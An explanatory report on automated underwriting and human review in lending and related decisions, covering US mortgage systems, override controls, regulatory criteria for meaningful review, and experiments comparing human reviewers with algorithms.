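US mortgage lenders have combined automatic acceptance with referral since the mid-1990s, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, each released a system that assesses applications. *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports that lenders used one of the two systems for around two thirds of the mortgages they made in 2023, including many that they did not sell to either company.

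Fannie Mae's system, Desktop Underwriter, uses facts such as the applicant's credit score, savings and debts. It returns "approve" if the risk is acceptable and Fannie Mae could buy the loan, and "refer with caution" if not. A lender can still refuse an approved applicant if it can't verify her income or if the house is worth less than expected. It can also assess a referred applicant by hand, a process called manual underwriting.

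The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures lenders against losses on mortgages. Lenders use its scoring algorithm, TOTAL, through systems such as Desktop Underwriter. According to HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard* page, "Accept" means that the FHA will insure the loan without manual underwriting, and "Refer" means that an FHA-approved underwriter must assess it. Lenders are not allowed to approve or refuse a mortgage based on TOTAL's assessment alone.

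An "Accept" is reliable only if the data behind it is. HUD's *II.A.4.e. Final Underwriting Decision (TOTAL)* (2015), a section of the FHA handbook, required the lender to verify that everything it had entered was true, complete and consistent with the documents. In some cases the lender must also downgrade an accepted file, which means treating it as a "Refer" and underwriting it manually. FHA training slides from the same period require a downgrade if the file contains information that TOTAL cannot evaluate. Errors in the credit report can also lead to a downgrade.

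In 2013 HUD added a much broader trigger. Lenders had to downgrade every accepted applicant with a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income, even if nothing in the file was missing or contradictory. This rule overrules the algorithm for a whole class of borrowers, whatever their individual circumstances, so it needs evidence that people judge that class better than the algorithm does.

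### What happened when the systems referred fewer borrowers

Two later changes to the mortgage systems provide some evidence on that point. Until July 2017, Desktop Underwriter applied extra conditions to applicants whose debt payments would take between 45% and 50% of their income. One way to satisfy them was to borrow less than 80% of the home's value, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Fannie Expects More Business From DTI Shift*. Fannie Mae had imposed the conditions because lenders' figures for income and debt had become unreliable before the financial crisis. By 2017 the data had improved, and a software update removed the conditions.

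Rahman (2024), in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*, studied the effects of the update. Before it, the system withheld approval from about half of the applicants in this range and from about 10% of those with lower ratios. Afterwards the two rates were similar. To find out whether lenders' own decisions also changed, Rahman compared counties where lenders relied heavily on Desktop Underwriter with counties where they relied on it less, from 2014 to 2019. Approval rates in the two groups moved in parallel until the update and then diverged. The estimated increase in the approval rate was 5 percentage points for a county where lenders used the system for every application. Lenders used it for 46% of loans, which implies an overall increase of about 2.3 points.

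To assess credit risk, Rahman checked whether borrowers fell 90 days behind within two years, using loans bought by Fannie Mae that had ratios between 40% and 50% and were made within seven months of the update. After the update, delinquency did not rise significantly more among loans above 45% than among the others. But the estimates allow for an increase of up to about 0.3 percentage points. Rahman considers that small, but only 1.3% of conventional loans had gone delinquent before the update, so it would be an increase of roughly a quarter. The economy was also strong, although Rahman found no increase even in the areas where unemployment grew most.

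Despite these figures, Fannie Mae changed the software again in March 2018, after a surge in loans with high debt-to-income ratios had alarmed some private mortgage insurers, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Fannie Mae Updates DU After Surge in High-DTI Loans* (2018). A 50% ceiling on the ratio remains. Hollier's *Fannie’s DU More Restrictive Than Freddie* (2026) reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis believe the ceiling restricts credit more than regulation requires.

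The rise in approvals also suggests that, for some borrowers, "refer with caution" had been a refusal in practice. Lenders had always been free to assess referred applicants by hand. If they had done so thoroughly and approved everyone who deserved a loan, a more generous recommendation should have changed little.

A staff shortage may explain part of this, since approvals rose less in states with more loan officers per applicant. Lenders may also have refused referred applicants because they could not count on selling the loans to Fannie Mae. Approvals rose more where non-bank lenders, which depend on selling their loans, had a large share of the market. Rahman's data can't fully separate the two explanations.

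Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024), in *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, examined the end of the FHA's blanket downgrade in August 2016. They compared borrowers with credit scores below 620 to higher-scoring borrowers, whom the rule had never covered. Lending to the affected group rose by 10.3%, and the researchers detected no increase in delinquency among loans with similar debt ratios. Because more people were borrowing at high debt ratios, the FHA's loans as a whole could still have become riskier.

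The number of loans rose by 10% for White borrowers but only 1% for Black borrowers, and by 12% for higher-income borrowers but only 3% for lower-income ones. Gao and colleagues attribute about a third of the racial gap to lenders' decisions and the rest to differences in demand. They also tested whether overworked underwriters had been holding back loans, and found that lending grew more where underwriters were under less pressure from application volumes. If a staff shortage had been holding back loans, lending should have grown more where the pressure was greater, so this finding is a reason not to read too much into Rahman's result on loan officers.

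Both papers concern US mortgages, where a person still checks the documents after an automatic acceptance. There, compulsory manual underwriting excluded many borrowers without measurably reducing delinquency. A lender that wants to send a whole category of applicants to manual review should therefore test whether the reviews catch any problems.

### Overrides in each direction

An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation, either by approving a case it recommended declining or by declining one it recommended approving. Approving a referred case is not necessarily an override, because the system may have made no recommendation.

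An underwriter might override a recommended decline because the applicant's missed payments all date from a hospital stay, or override a recommended approval because the applicant's employer closed last week. Wrong declines don't show up in a bank's losses, so a bank that uses losses to monitor overrides will tightly control those that approve loans but hardly notice those that decline them.

Reason codes help with both. These are standard labels that an underwriter must choose from when she departs from the recommendation, such as "one-off event, now over" or "income higher than the model's figure". Each should refer to a document or fact that a colleague can check. Suppose underwriters approve 100 applicants under "one-off event" and the model predicted 12 defaults among them. If six default, the underwriters probably know something that the model doesn't account for. If 15 do, the bank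 should question whether the code is a good reason to override the model.

Limits on overrides can apply to the size of the loan and to how far the score is past the cut-off. An underwriter might be allowed to approve up to €10,000 alone for applicants at 15% or below, and need a second signature outside those limits. Some rules, such as a legal minimum age, should allow no override at all. A fixed monthly quota is a bad idea because an applicant's chances would depend on whether the underwriter had already used it up. An unusual number of overrides is better treated as a reason to investigate, as part of monitoring.

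Requiring a second approval for every harsh override is harder to justify, since it takes time from other applicants. A reasonable compromise is to require one when the reason rests on the underwriter's impression, such as "the applicant seemed evasive", and to accept one signature when it rests on a document, such as an employer's insolvency notice.

### The Earnest settlement

Underwriters at Earnest Operations, an American student lender, allegedly did not follow the company's written rule on second approval. In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and change its practices, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations, and no court tested them. The details come from the settlement itself, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*.

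Earnest's models recommended whether to approve an applicant and at what interest rate. Its policies required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception. The Attorney General alleged that, in practice, individual underwriters could override the models on both approval and price until 2018. Earnest had no written policy on how to make these exceptions and no practice of recording them. A five-page appendix listed factors to consider but did not explain how to balance them. An underwriter could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, and some applicants with similar finances received different outcomes.

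The allegations about automatic refusals concerned "knockout rules", fixed conditions that an applicant had to meet before the lender would assess her further. Until June 2023, one rule rejected anyone who was neither a citizen nor a holder of a green card, the US permit for permanent residence. It rejected these applicants before they could submit a full application, so nobody considered whether they could repay. According to the Attorney General, the rule created a risk of discrimination by national origin. An exception process could have helped these applicants only if it ran before the rule.

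The reason codes were also unreliable. Employees who refused an applicant by hand had to choose from a drop-down menu that lacked many of the actual reasons, including educational factors that the models used. If the true reason was missing, they allegedly picked another, and the applicant received a false explanation. Sometimes the software produced no specific reason, and an employee had to work out why the model had refused someone without seeing how it reached that result.

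The Attorney General also alleged that Earnest built a later model at least partly to reproduce its earlier lending decisions. If so, undocumented human judgments could have continued to affect applicants after the underwriters lost their discretion. A lender that trains a model on past decisions needs to know which of them were overrides and why those overrides were made.

The settlement requires Earnest to drop the green-card rule. Earnest must also keep an inventory of all its knockout rules, test them every year for discriminatory effects and name someone responsible for them. Underwriters may still use their judgment, but Earnest must train them, review their decisions annually, put controls on overrides and keep records of their decisions for at least four years. It must also be able to check the accuracy of every reason it gives in a refusal notice. The terms don't prescribe reason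 codes or second signatures for overrides, so Earnest has to design its own override controls. They also don't require a person to review automatic refusals.

### When the queue is longer than the working month

Records, second signatures and referrals all take time. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a month and refers 12% of them to underwriters, either because of their score or as exceptions. At 20 minutes each, those 1,200 cases need 400 hours. If the underwriters have 360 hours, they can decide 1,080 cases, which leaves 120 undecided.

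Even this small shortfall accumulates. After six months, 720 people are waiting, and a new applicant waits about 20 days. Demand also fluctuates. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan note that before automation, lenders had to hire many extra underwriters whenever falling interest rates led homeowners to refinance.

| Remedy | What happens to the 120 cases | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower referral band | Software decides them | Applicants if it refuses them, mostly the bank if it approves them |
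| Priority by harm | The least urgent cases wait | Applicants with less at stake |
| More staff | Underwriters decide them | The bank, and perhaps its borrowers through higher prices |
| Default outcome | A rule decides them after a deadline | Applicants if the default is refusal, mostly the bank if it is approval |

The bank has to choose which end of the band to cut. In the car-loan example, a review costs €40, and the underwriter approves 80% of good borrowers and stops half of the defaulters. If the bank automatically refuses 120 applicants with a score of 12%, it earns only about €1,100 less than if it had paid to review them. The underwriter would have approved about 84 applicants who would have repaid and seven who would have defaulted.

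If it instead automatically approves 120 applicants with a score of 8%, it gives up about €1,500. About five defaulters whom the underwriter would have stopped get a loan, but so do 22 good borrowers whom she would have refused. For an extra €400 a month, the bank can shorten its queue without automatically refusing anyone. This works only for cases referred for their score, because a file with two conflicting salaries needs a person however narrow the band is.

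A bank may be slow to hire more reviewers because reviews near the edge of the band earn it very little, and most of the benefit goes to applicants. Another 40 hours of review a month would stop the queue from growing, and a further 240 hours would clear a backlog of 720 cases.

Ordering the queue by potential harm reduces the damage caused by delays. An applicant who will lose a house purchase on Friday should come before one who wants a second credit card. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) suggests how much a good order can help. Its method changes characteristics such as race and sex in each file, rescores it and ranks the cases by how far the score moves. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the people harmed, against 6% when reviewers selected cases by group membership. But Barach counted people as harmed if the same change would have reversed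 their rejection, so the ranking had a built-in advantage. The test also used public datasets on income and reoffending, not real hiring or lending decisions. A queue ordered by harm needs a maximum waiting time, or the cases at the bottom may never reach an underwriter.

If cases are decided by default when the review deadline passes, everyone gets an answer, but a default refusal rewards the lender for understaffing. No person has considered the refusal, so the EU and UK rules on automated decisions would probably apply. Since the organisation controls staffing, it should bear the consequences of delay where it safely can. A benefit agency, for example, can keep paying until a caseworker decides. A bank can't sensibly approve a suspected fraud just because a deadline has passed, but it can tell applicants how long the wait will be so that honest ones can try elsewhere.

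The 200 random checks need another 67 hours a month, and a manager under pressure will be tempted to cancel them first because no customer is waiting for the result. Underwriters can also clear the backlog without anyone choosing a remedy. If they spend 18 minutes on each case instead of 20, the 1,200 reviews fit exactly into 360 hours. The lender's figures will then show an empty queue, but underwriters may have saved the two minutes by not phoning the applicant's employer.

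## What makes human review meaningful

Human review is meaningful only if the reviewer could have noticed a wrong outcome and changed it. Reviewers need the authority to change the outcome, the evidence behind it, the competence to judge that evidence and enough time. They must also be able to disagree with the system without the lender punishing them. A signature alone doesn't show that a review met these conditions. If an underwriter skips a call to the applicant's employer to save two minutes and signs the file, the lender's records will still show that a person made the decision.

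The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 lists the criteria that human involvement must meet for a decision to fall outside the UK rules on automated decisions. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 covers the choice of overseers. The wording matches only some of the five conditions.

| Condition | ICO draft: the reviewer should... | EU AI Act: the overseer should... |
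|---|---|---|
| Authority | "have discretion and authority to alter the decision" | be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output |
| Evidence | "take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based" | be able to "correctly interpret" the output |
| Competence | "be suitably trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks" | "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system |
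| Time | No criterion | No express requirement, though Article 26 requires "necessary support" |
| No penalty for disagreeing | No criterion | No express requirement |

The ICO wants the reviewer to meet its criteria in every decision about a person. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires only that the system make human oversight possible, so a lender could buy a fully compliant system and never override its outputs.

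The ICO's March text on AI and automated decisions is probably still a draft, so its wording may change. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO had indicated that final guidance would follow in the summer, according to Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice*. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027. The regulator was due to become the Information Commission on 30 September (ICO, 2026).

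### How each condition can fail

A reviewer lacks authority if she can comment on a declined application but cannot approve it. The Dutch data protection authority found a similar weakness at Uber, which it fined €824,990,000 in August 2026. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, according to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*. The authority accepted that Uber could have people review these decisions, but held that the review had to be effective and able to change the outcome, and that Uber's was not (Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*). Uber has appealed.

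The evidence condition fails when the reviewer sees only what the system extracted, such as a misread salary without the payslip it came from. Understanding exactly what a 12% score means, which is roughly what Article 14 requires, won't help her notice the mistake. The ICO sets a stricter standard for reviews that a customer requests after an automated decision. According to its *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the organisation should give the reviewer "all relevant data and original facts" that the system used, and the reviewer should consider any new evidence from the customer.

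Both texts define competence as understanding the system, but a reviewer also has to understand the subject matter. An insurance adjuster may know the claims software thoroughly and still be unable to tell a burst pipe from years of slow seepage, which the policy excludes.

It is easier to check whether a reviewer had enough time. An underwriter who confirms 400 recommendations in a seven-hour day has about a minute for each, so she cannot have read bank statements that take ten minutes per case. The ICO's draft requires her to review the decision "at an appropriate point", which covers when she steps in but not how long she has.

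Reviewers can be penalised in subtle ways for overriding the system. A bank might count every defaulted loan that an underwriter approved against the system's advice, but not the defaults the system recommended. She can then protect her record by always agreeing with the system. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO said reviewers had to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system. The ICO's 2026 list leaves this out, but the ICO calls the list non-exhaustive, so it could still take penalties into account.

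Organisations tend to think well of their own human review. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight. More than 30 employers voluntarily helped the ICO examine recruitment, and many of them described their tools as decision support. However, Inside Privacy reports that the evidence suggested humans were often not meaningfully involved.

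### How good review decays

A reviewer may meet all five conditions in her first week but check much less a year later. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to miss errors even when they have the information to catch them. For example, an underwriter may accept the extracted salary on her screen without opening the payslip.

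Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer seen, affects people who do read the file. An underwriter who first sees "12%, decline" may search the bank statements for what is wrong with the applicant and give less weight to three years of steady pay. Fatigue makes both problems worse towards the end of a shift, since accepting the recommendation takes the least effort.

A reviewer may also check less when the system is usually right, as Athey and colleagues' model predicted. If it is wrong in one file in 50, she will check an average of 49 correct files for each mistake she finds. Dell'Acqua modelled this choice for recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A recruiter uses an AI's signal to estimate the probability that a candidate is good. She can rely on that estimate or investigate, which takes effort $C$ on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. Investigation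 always reveals the truth, so she investigates only if the probability lies between $C$ and $1-C$. A more precise AI pushes more of her estimates towards 0 or 1, so she investigates less often.

Suppose half the candidates are good and $C$ is 0.1. By Dell'Acqua's formulas, a recruiter whose AI would be right 75% of the time on its own investigates 80% of candidates and makes the wrong decision on 1.0% of them. If the AI would be right 85% of the time, she investigates only 49% and gets 1.6% wrong, so the better AI leads to more mistakes. With a nearly perfect AI the mistakes disappear again, so the risk of mistakes is greatest at intermediate levels of accuracy. The result depends on the generous assumption that investigation never fails.

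### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. They judged only whether each candidate's maths ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time.

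Dell'Acqua told the recruiters how accurate their AI was. They judged four applications without help, then eight for practice with feedback after each one, then the 32 that counted. After excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, Dell'Acqua had 5,184 assessments. The table's figure for each AI is the average for recruiters without AI plus that AI's estimated effect.

| AI | Followed its advice | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
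|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Always right | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI clearly spent longer on each application, but the evidence that they also decided better is thin. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, the gap was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

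The phrase "falling asleep" also fits the accuracy results badly. Recruiters who accepted every recommendation from the 85% accurate AI would have been right 85% of the time. The recruiters who actually used it were right 74% of the time, so they must have rejected a lot of good advice. Those with the perfect AI could only lose accuracy by disagreeing with it, but they still disagreed in about 15% of cases. The experiment is good early evidence that people put in less time when they know the system is better, but it doesn't establish that a lender should buy a worse model.

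### Admissions officers who barely responded to the score

If reviewers simply follow the score a system displays, a different score should lead to a different decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 19,545 real applications to a selective American university. The researchers trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different past data, and each model rated applicants' chance of admission from 1 to 10. The two ratings differed for 73% of applicants, and the average gap across all applicants was about 1.5 points. Chance determined which model's rating the admissions officers saw for each applicant.

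Where the ratings differed, showing officers the higher one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.21). The effect also did not grow consistently as the gap between the ratings widened. These results are hard to reconcile with officers mechanically following the rating.

"Barely responded" may understate the effect, because only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower rating. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 1.1, and a rise of 1.1 points would improve such an applicant's chances by more than a quarter.

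The result also doesn't show that the officers were correcting the model. Lee and colleagues point out that the officers may have used the ratings sensibly, discounting small differences, or may have given them little weight at all. An officer who never looks at the rating decides independently of the model but doesn't oversee it.

The two experiments differ in ways that matter to a lender. The recruiters had short profiles, spent about half a minute or less on each, and received a recommendation on whether to interview. The admissions officers had essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the rating as a rough guide to which files deserved attention. An underwriter with one minute and a screen marked "decline" is much closer to the recruiters' position.

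### Why 98% agreement proves nothing by itself

If an underwriter agrees with 98% of a model's recommendations, a regulator may suspect rubber-stamping, while her bank may cite the same figure as proof that the model is good. In each of the three cases below, she handles 1,000 recommendations and overrides 20.

| What happens | System's errors | Errors she corrects | Good recommendations she spoils | Errors left |
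|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reads everything, and the system is accurate | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| She notices only the obvious errors of a weaker system | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| She overrides 20 files at random to look independent | 100 | 2 | 18 | 116 |

Her review is perfect in the first case, but in the last, customers would be better off without her. A lower agreement rate isn't necessarily better either, as the recruiters with the perfect AI showed.

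The bank needs to know what share of the system's errors a reviewer catches and what share of its good recommendations she leaves alone. It can't work out either from how often she agrees with the system, because that depends just as much on how often the system is wrong. According to Data Protection Report, the ICO in 2019 wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. Evidence of genuine assessment matters more than the rate of agreement. In its current draft, the ICO likewise asks organisations to record how the reviewer was involved.

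### Green's argument against oversight requirements

The policy scholar Ben Green thinks the problem goes deeper than careless reviewers. In his 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 such policies. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments allow agencies to use risky algorithms on condition that people oversee them.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight these policies ask of them.
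3. So the condition leaves the algorithm's flaws in place while making its use look safe.
4. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

The second premise matters most, and the research that Lee and colleagues review on it is mixed. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations, where intervention matters. But De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers on a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when the system displayed the wrong score, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Oversight sometimes works, but a requirement that merely assumes it will work is hard to defend. Michigan's fraud findings, for example, were often wrong even when a person had been involved.

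The natural reply to Green is that an institution can test its reviewers before relying on them. A bank could give an underwriter 80 old files, 40 with a wrong recommendation and 40 with a correct one. If she catches 30 of the 40 errors, the best estimate of her detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 59% to 87%. The test must include correct recommendations because an underwriter who overrode everything would catch every error.

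Green would accept much of this. He proposes that agencies should have to produce evidence that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and then put their case to public review. He mainly disagrees with organisations that cite a human reviewer without such evidence. Neither the ICO's criteria nor Article 14 requires organisations to measure how many errors their reviewers catch, so the law does not yet address most of his criticism.

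Testing is limited because a reviewer can correct an algorithm's mistakes only within the task the agency has set. This limit matters more in public agencies than in banks. For example, if an agency picks benefit claimants for investigation partly by neighbourhood, a reviewer can do her job perfectly by confirming that each address is right without making the policy any less objectionable.

### Which remedies are worth the trouble

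The most direct remedy for anchoring is for the reviewer to decide before seeing the recommendation, as in the random checks. She can still change her mind afterwards, but the bank has a record of her first judgment and what changed it. This takes longer, however. If judging a file unaided takes 20 minutes and checking a recommendation takes 12, doing this for all 1,200 referrals a lender receives each month adds 160 hours of work. Limiting it to account closures, stopped benefits and a tenth of ordinary files, chosen unpredictably, seems more realistic.

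Showing the system's reasons helps if each one points to something the reviewer can check. For example, "Income fell 40% last year" may lead her to discover that the applicant was on parental leave. But reasons can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) reported that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. This risk seems particularly high when a language model writes a fluent paragraph for every refusal. The system should therefore show the documents behind its reasons.

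To seed test cases, the organisation adds files with known errors to the normal queue. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of luggage. Seeding measures how well reviewers detect errors under real working conditions, and it gives them a reason to stay alert when real errors are rare. The software must stop seeded files from reaching customers, and the files must look ordinary so that reviewers don't learn to spot them. Seeding can't replace a random sample of real decisions, because it only tests for known kinds of error.

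Minimum review times are the weakest of these remedies. They prevent two-second approvals, but a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. Even in the recruiter experiment, where the extra time was voluntary, recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer per application without clicking on detectably more information. Review time is more useful as a warning sign. If an underwriter's typical review is shorter than the time it takes to read the documents, her manager should find out why. The manager may have given her too many files.

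A bank that can adopt only one of these should probably choose seeded cases, because they would also show whether the others are working. This recommendation is based more on reasoning than on trials in lending.

### The nH Predict litigation

UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer, faces a lawsuit over whether its human review was real. Its subsidiary naviHealth used nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital, for instance in a nursing home. The estates of two patients sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 (*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). Both patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the public health insurance programme for older Americans.

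The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict's predictions in place of doctors' judgment to stop paying for care. They also allege that it set employees a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined those who deviated. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what a patient may need, and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

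In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. The contract claim relies on statements in members' plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so he made no finding about how UnitedHealth used the tool. In the Uber decision, the Dutch authority did make findings, though an appeal could overturn them.

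If the allegations are true, the review would fail mainly because of the penalty for disagreeing. Even an experienced doctor with the complete medical record and full authority to extend a stay would have little practical freedom to act on that record if they expected discipline for exceeding a 1% margin, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. If UnitedHealth's account is true, the prediction could be wrong about a patient without affecting her coverage.

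The plaintiffs' best-known figure doesn't show which account is right. They allege that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean about 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. Patients with the strongest cases may have been the most likely to appeal. A high reversal rate is a good reason to investigate, and the ICO treats frequent changes after human review as a possible sign of a faulty system. But a doctor who read every record and applied too strict a standard could produce the same rate as one who read nothing. A court would need to know which records the doctors opened before signing, how long they spent on them, and what happened to employees whose patients stayed longer than predicted to tell the two apart.

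## Whether human review improves decisions

A doctor can read every record before refusing care and still make a worse decision than the software would have. To find out whether reviewers improve decisions, researchers have to compare outcomes with and without human review. This is difficult in lending because a bank rarely learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### Selective labels

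Suppose a model and an underwriter both judge 1,000 loan applicants, and the underwriter has the final say.

| | Underwriter approves | Underwriter declines |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommends approval | 600 people, 24 default | 100 people, outcome unknown |
| Model recommends decline | 80 people, 12 default | 220 people, outcome unknown |

The underwriter approved 80 loans against the model's advice, and the bank can judge those decisions by their results. If it earns €300 on a good loan and loses €2,700 on a default, as in the car-loan example, it lost €12,000 on those loans. It can't judge the 100 refusals in the same way, because its records don't show how many of those applicants would have defaulted. If five would have defaulted, the refusals cost the bank another €15,000 in lost profit, and it would have done better to follow the model. If 20 would have defaulted, the refusals saved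 €30,000, and the underwriter improved the bank's result by €18,000 overall.

A lender's own decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, which machine learning calls a label. This problem is called selective labels. A bank might fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that the applicants its underwriter refused would have repaid as often as approved applicants with similar scores. But the underwriter may have refused them for a reason that the score doesn't reflect, such as an employer that is about to close, and the assumption would then leave out what she knew.

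A better solution is to randomly assign who judges each application, or which lenders may depart from the model. The groups then start out alike, so researchers can compare their overall results without knowing what would have happened to each refused applicant.

### Software against underwriters

From the end of 2012, an American lender that buys car loans from dealerships randomly sent each application either to an underwriter or to software that could do the underwriter's whole job. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that the software's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' loans and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

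The 6.8% is a relative figure. *Human vs. Machine* (2020), an early draft of the study, describes about 140,000 loans, half approved by underwriters and half by the software. It gives a default rate of 23.5% for the underwriters' loans, so the software's loans had about 16 fewer defaults per 1,000. The researchers did not see rejected applications, so they can't say whether the underwriters or the software refused more people who would have repaid. But both made about the same number of loans, so the software did not reduce defaults by lending to far fewer people.

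The underwriters and the software performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters did much worse on risky and complex ones, while the software's results stayed fairly stable. This casts doubt on lenders' practice of automating the easy files and sending the hard ones to people.

The way the underwriters were paid may partly explain the performance gap. They earned a monthly commission, and the lender had to outbid several others for each loan. An underwriter could therefore gain from a generous offer that won the loan, even if the loan was bad for the lender. The lender also restricted loans above 125% of the car's value for high-risk borrowers, so underwriters had a reason to favour risky loans just below that limit. Jansen and colleagues found a larger gap at thresholds where such conflicts of interest were likely.

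The experiment tested replacing underwriters with software and did not test having them review its recommendations. A salaried underwriter who sees those recommendations might do better than either the underwriters or the software did alone.

Models also depend on the present resembling the past. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examines American car loans during the COVID-19 pandemic, when that assumption failed. Lenders had not chosen at random which loans to use software for, so Khoei looked for credit scores at which a lender's use of software jumped.

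As an illustration, suppose a lender uses software for 40% of its loans to borrowers who score 739 and for 60% of those to borrowers who score 740. The two groups are almost identical, so a jump in defaults between them probably comes from the extra automation. If the default rate is 0.4 percentage points higher at 740, the estimated effect of automation is 0.4 divided by 0.2 (the difference in the share of loans automated), or 2 percentage points. Khoei made this comparison for loans from before and after the start of the pandemic. Like Jansen and colleagues, she studied only loans that lenders had made, so her results cover defaults but not applicants who were wrongly declined.

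Khoei found no significant difference between automated and human underwriting before the pandemic, but the automated loans defaulted more often afterwards. Jansen and colleagues had found the software's advantage mostly among riskier borrowers, whereas the thresholds in Khoei's study were at fairly high credit scores. Khoei's result therefore doesn't mean that the advantage reversed.

To cover those borrowers too, Khoei compared lenders that automated everything with lenders that also used underwriters. Results at the fully automated lenders worsened relative to the others, mainly for borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value. This second comparison is weaker because the two kinds of lender may differ in other ways.

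The underwriters seem to have become more cautious. Compared with the automated loans, theirs became smaller and shorter and covered less of the car's value. Khoei thinks the underwriters also gave less weight to credit scores that payment holidays had inflated, and anticipated layoffs in the industries the crisis hit hardest. Interest rates on automated loans rose at the same time, and the higher payments may have caused some of the extra defaults.

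A bank might have gotten part of the same benefit by tightening its cut-offs as soon as the crisis began. It is hard to tell how much of the difference came from underwriters' own judgment and how much from managers' instructions to be careful.

Lenders that used both methods sent only modestly more loans to underwriters during the pandemic. Their underwriters had little spare time, and hiring was slow. A bank that wants enough underwriters in a crisis therefore has to employ them in ordinary years too, when they may add little.

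### What people know that the model doesn't

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested whether people improve on a model when they can adjust its advice. The experiment involved 428 suppliers that give trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. The suppliers used a platform that scored nearly 500,000 customers and recommended a credit line for each.

The researchers gave a random half of the suppliers an on-screen slider that started at the recommended credit line. These suppliers could move it up or down to reflect their "expertise and private information". The others saw only the model's scores and recommendations. The researchers then compared results across each supplier's whole portfolio of customers, so they did not have to judge each refusal separately.

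The slider increased departures from the recommended credit lines by 18% relative to the control group. Suppliers with the slider did better overall on later payments and credit scores. But the improvement in credit risk came only from private firms that published no financial statements and had no social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms with a social media presence. A supplier's knowledge of its customers seems to help only when the model has very little data about them, and the number of such customers should shrink as models use more kinds of data.

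Suppliers with the slider ended up with worse credit risk among the customers they competed for. They also gained more orders, so they may have accepted the risk to win business. The model predicted late payment, not sales, so a supplier could depart from its predictions for a good commercial reason and still look worse on credit risk.

The experiment was short, and suppliers in the control group could still ignore the model. Trade credit also differs from consumer lending because the supplier often knows the customer from earlier orders. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board, so an independent replication would be useful.

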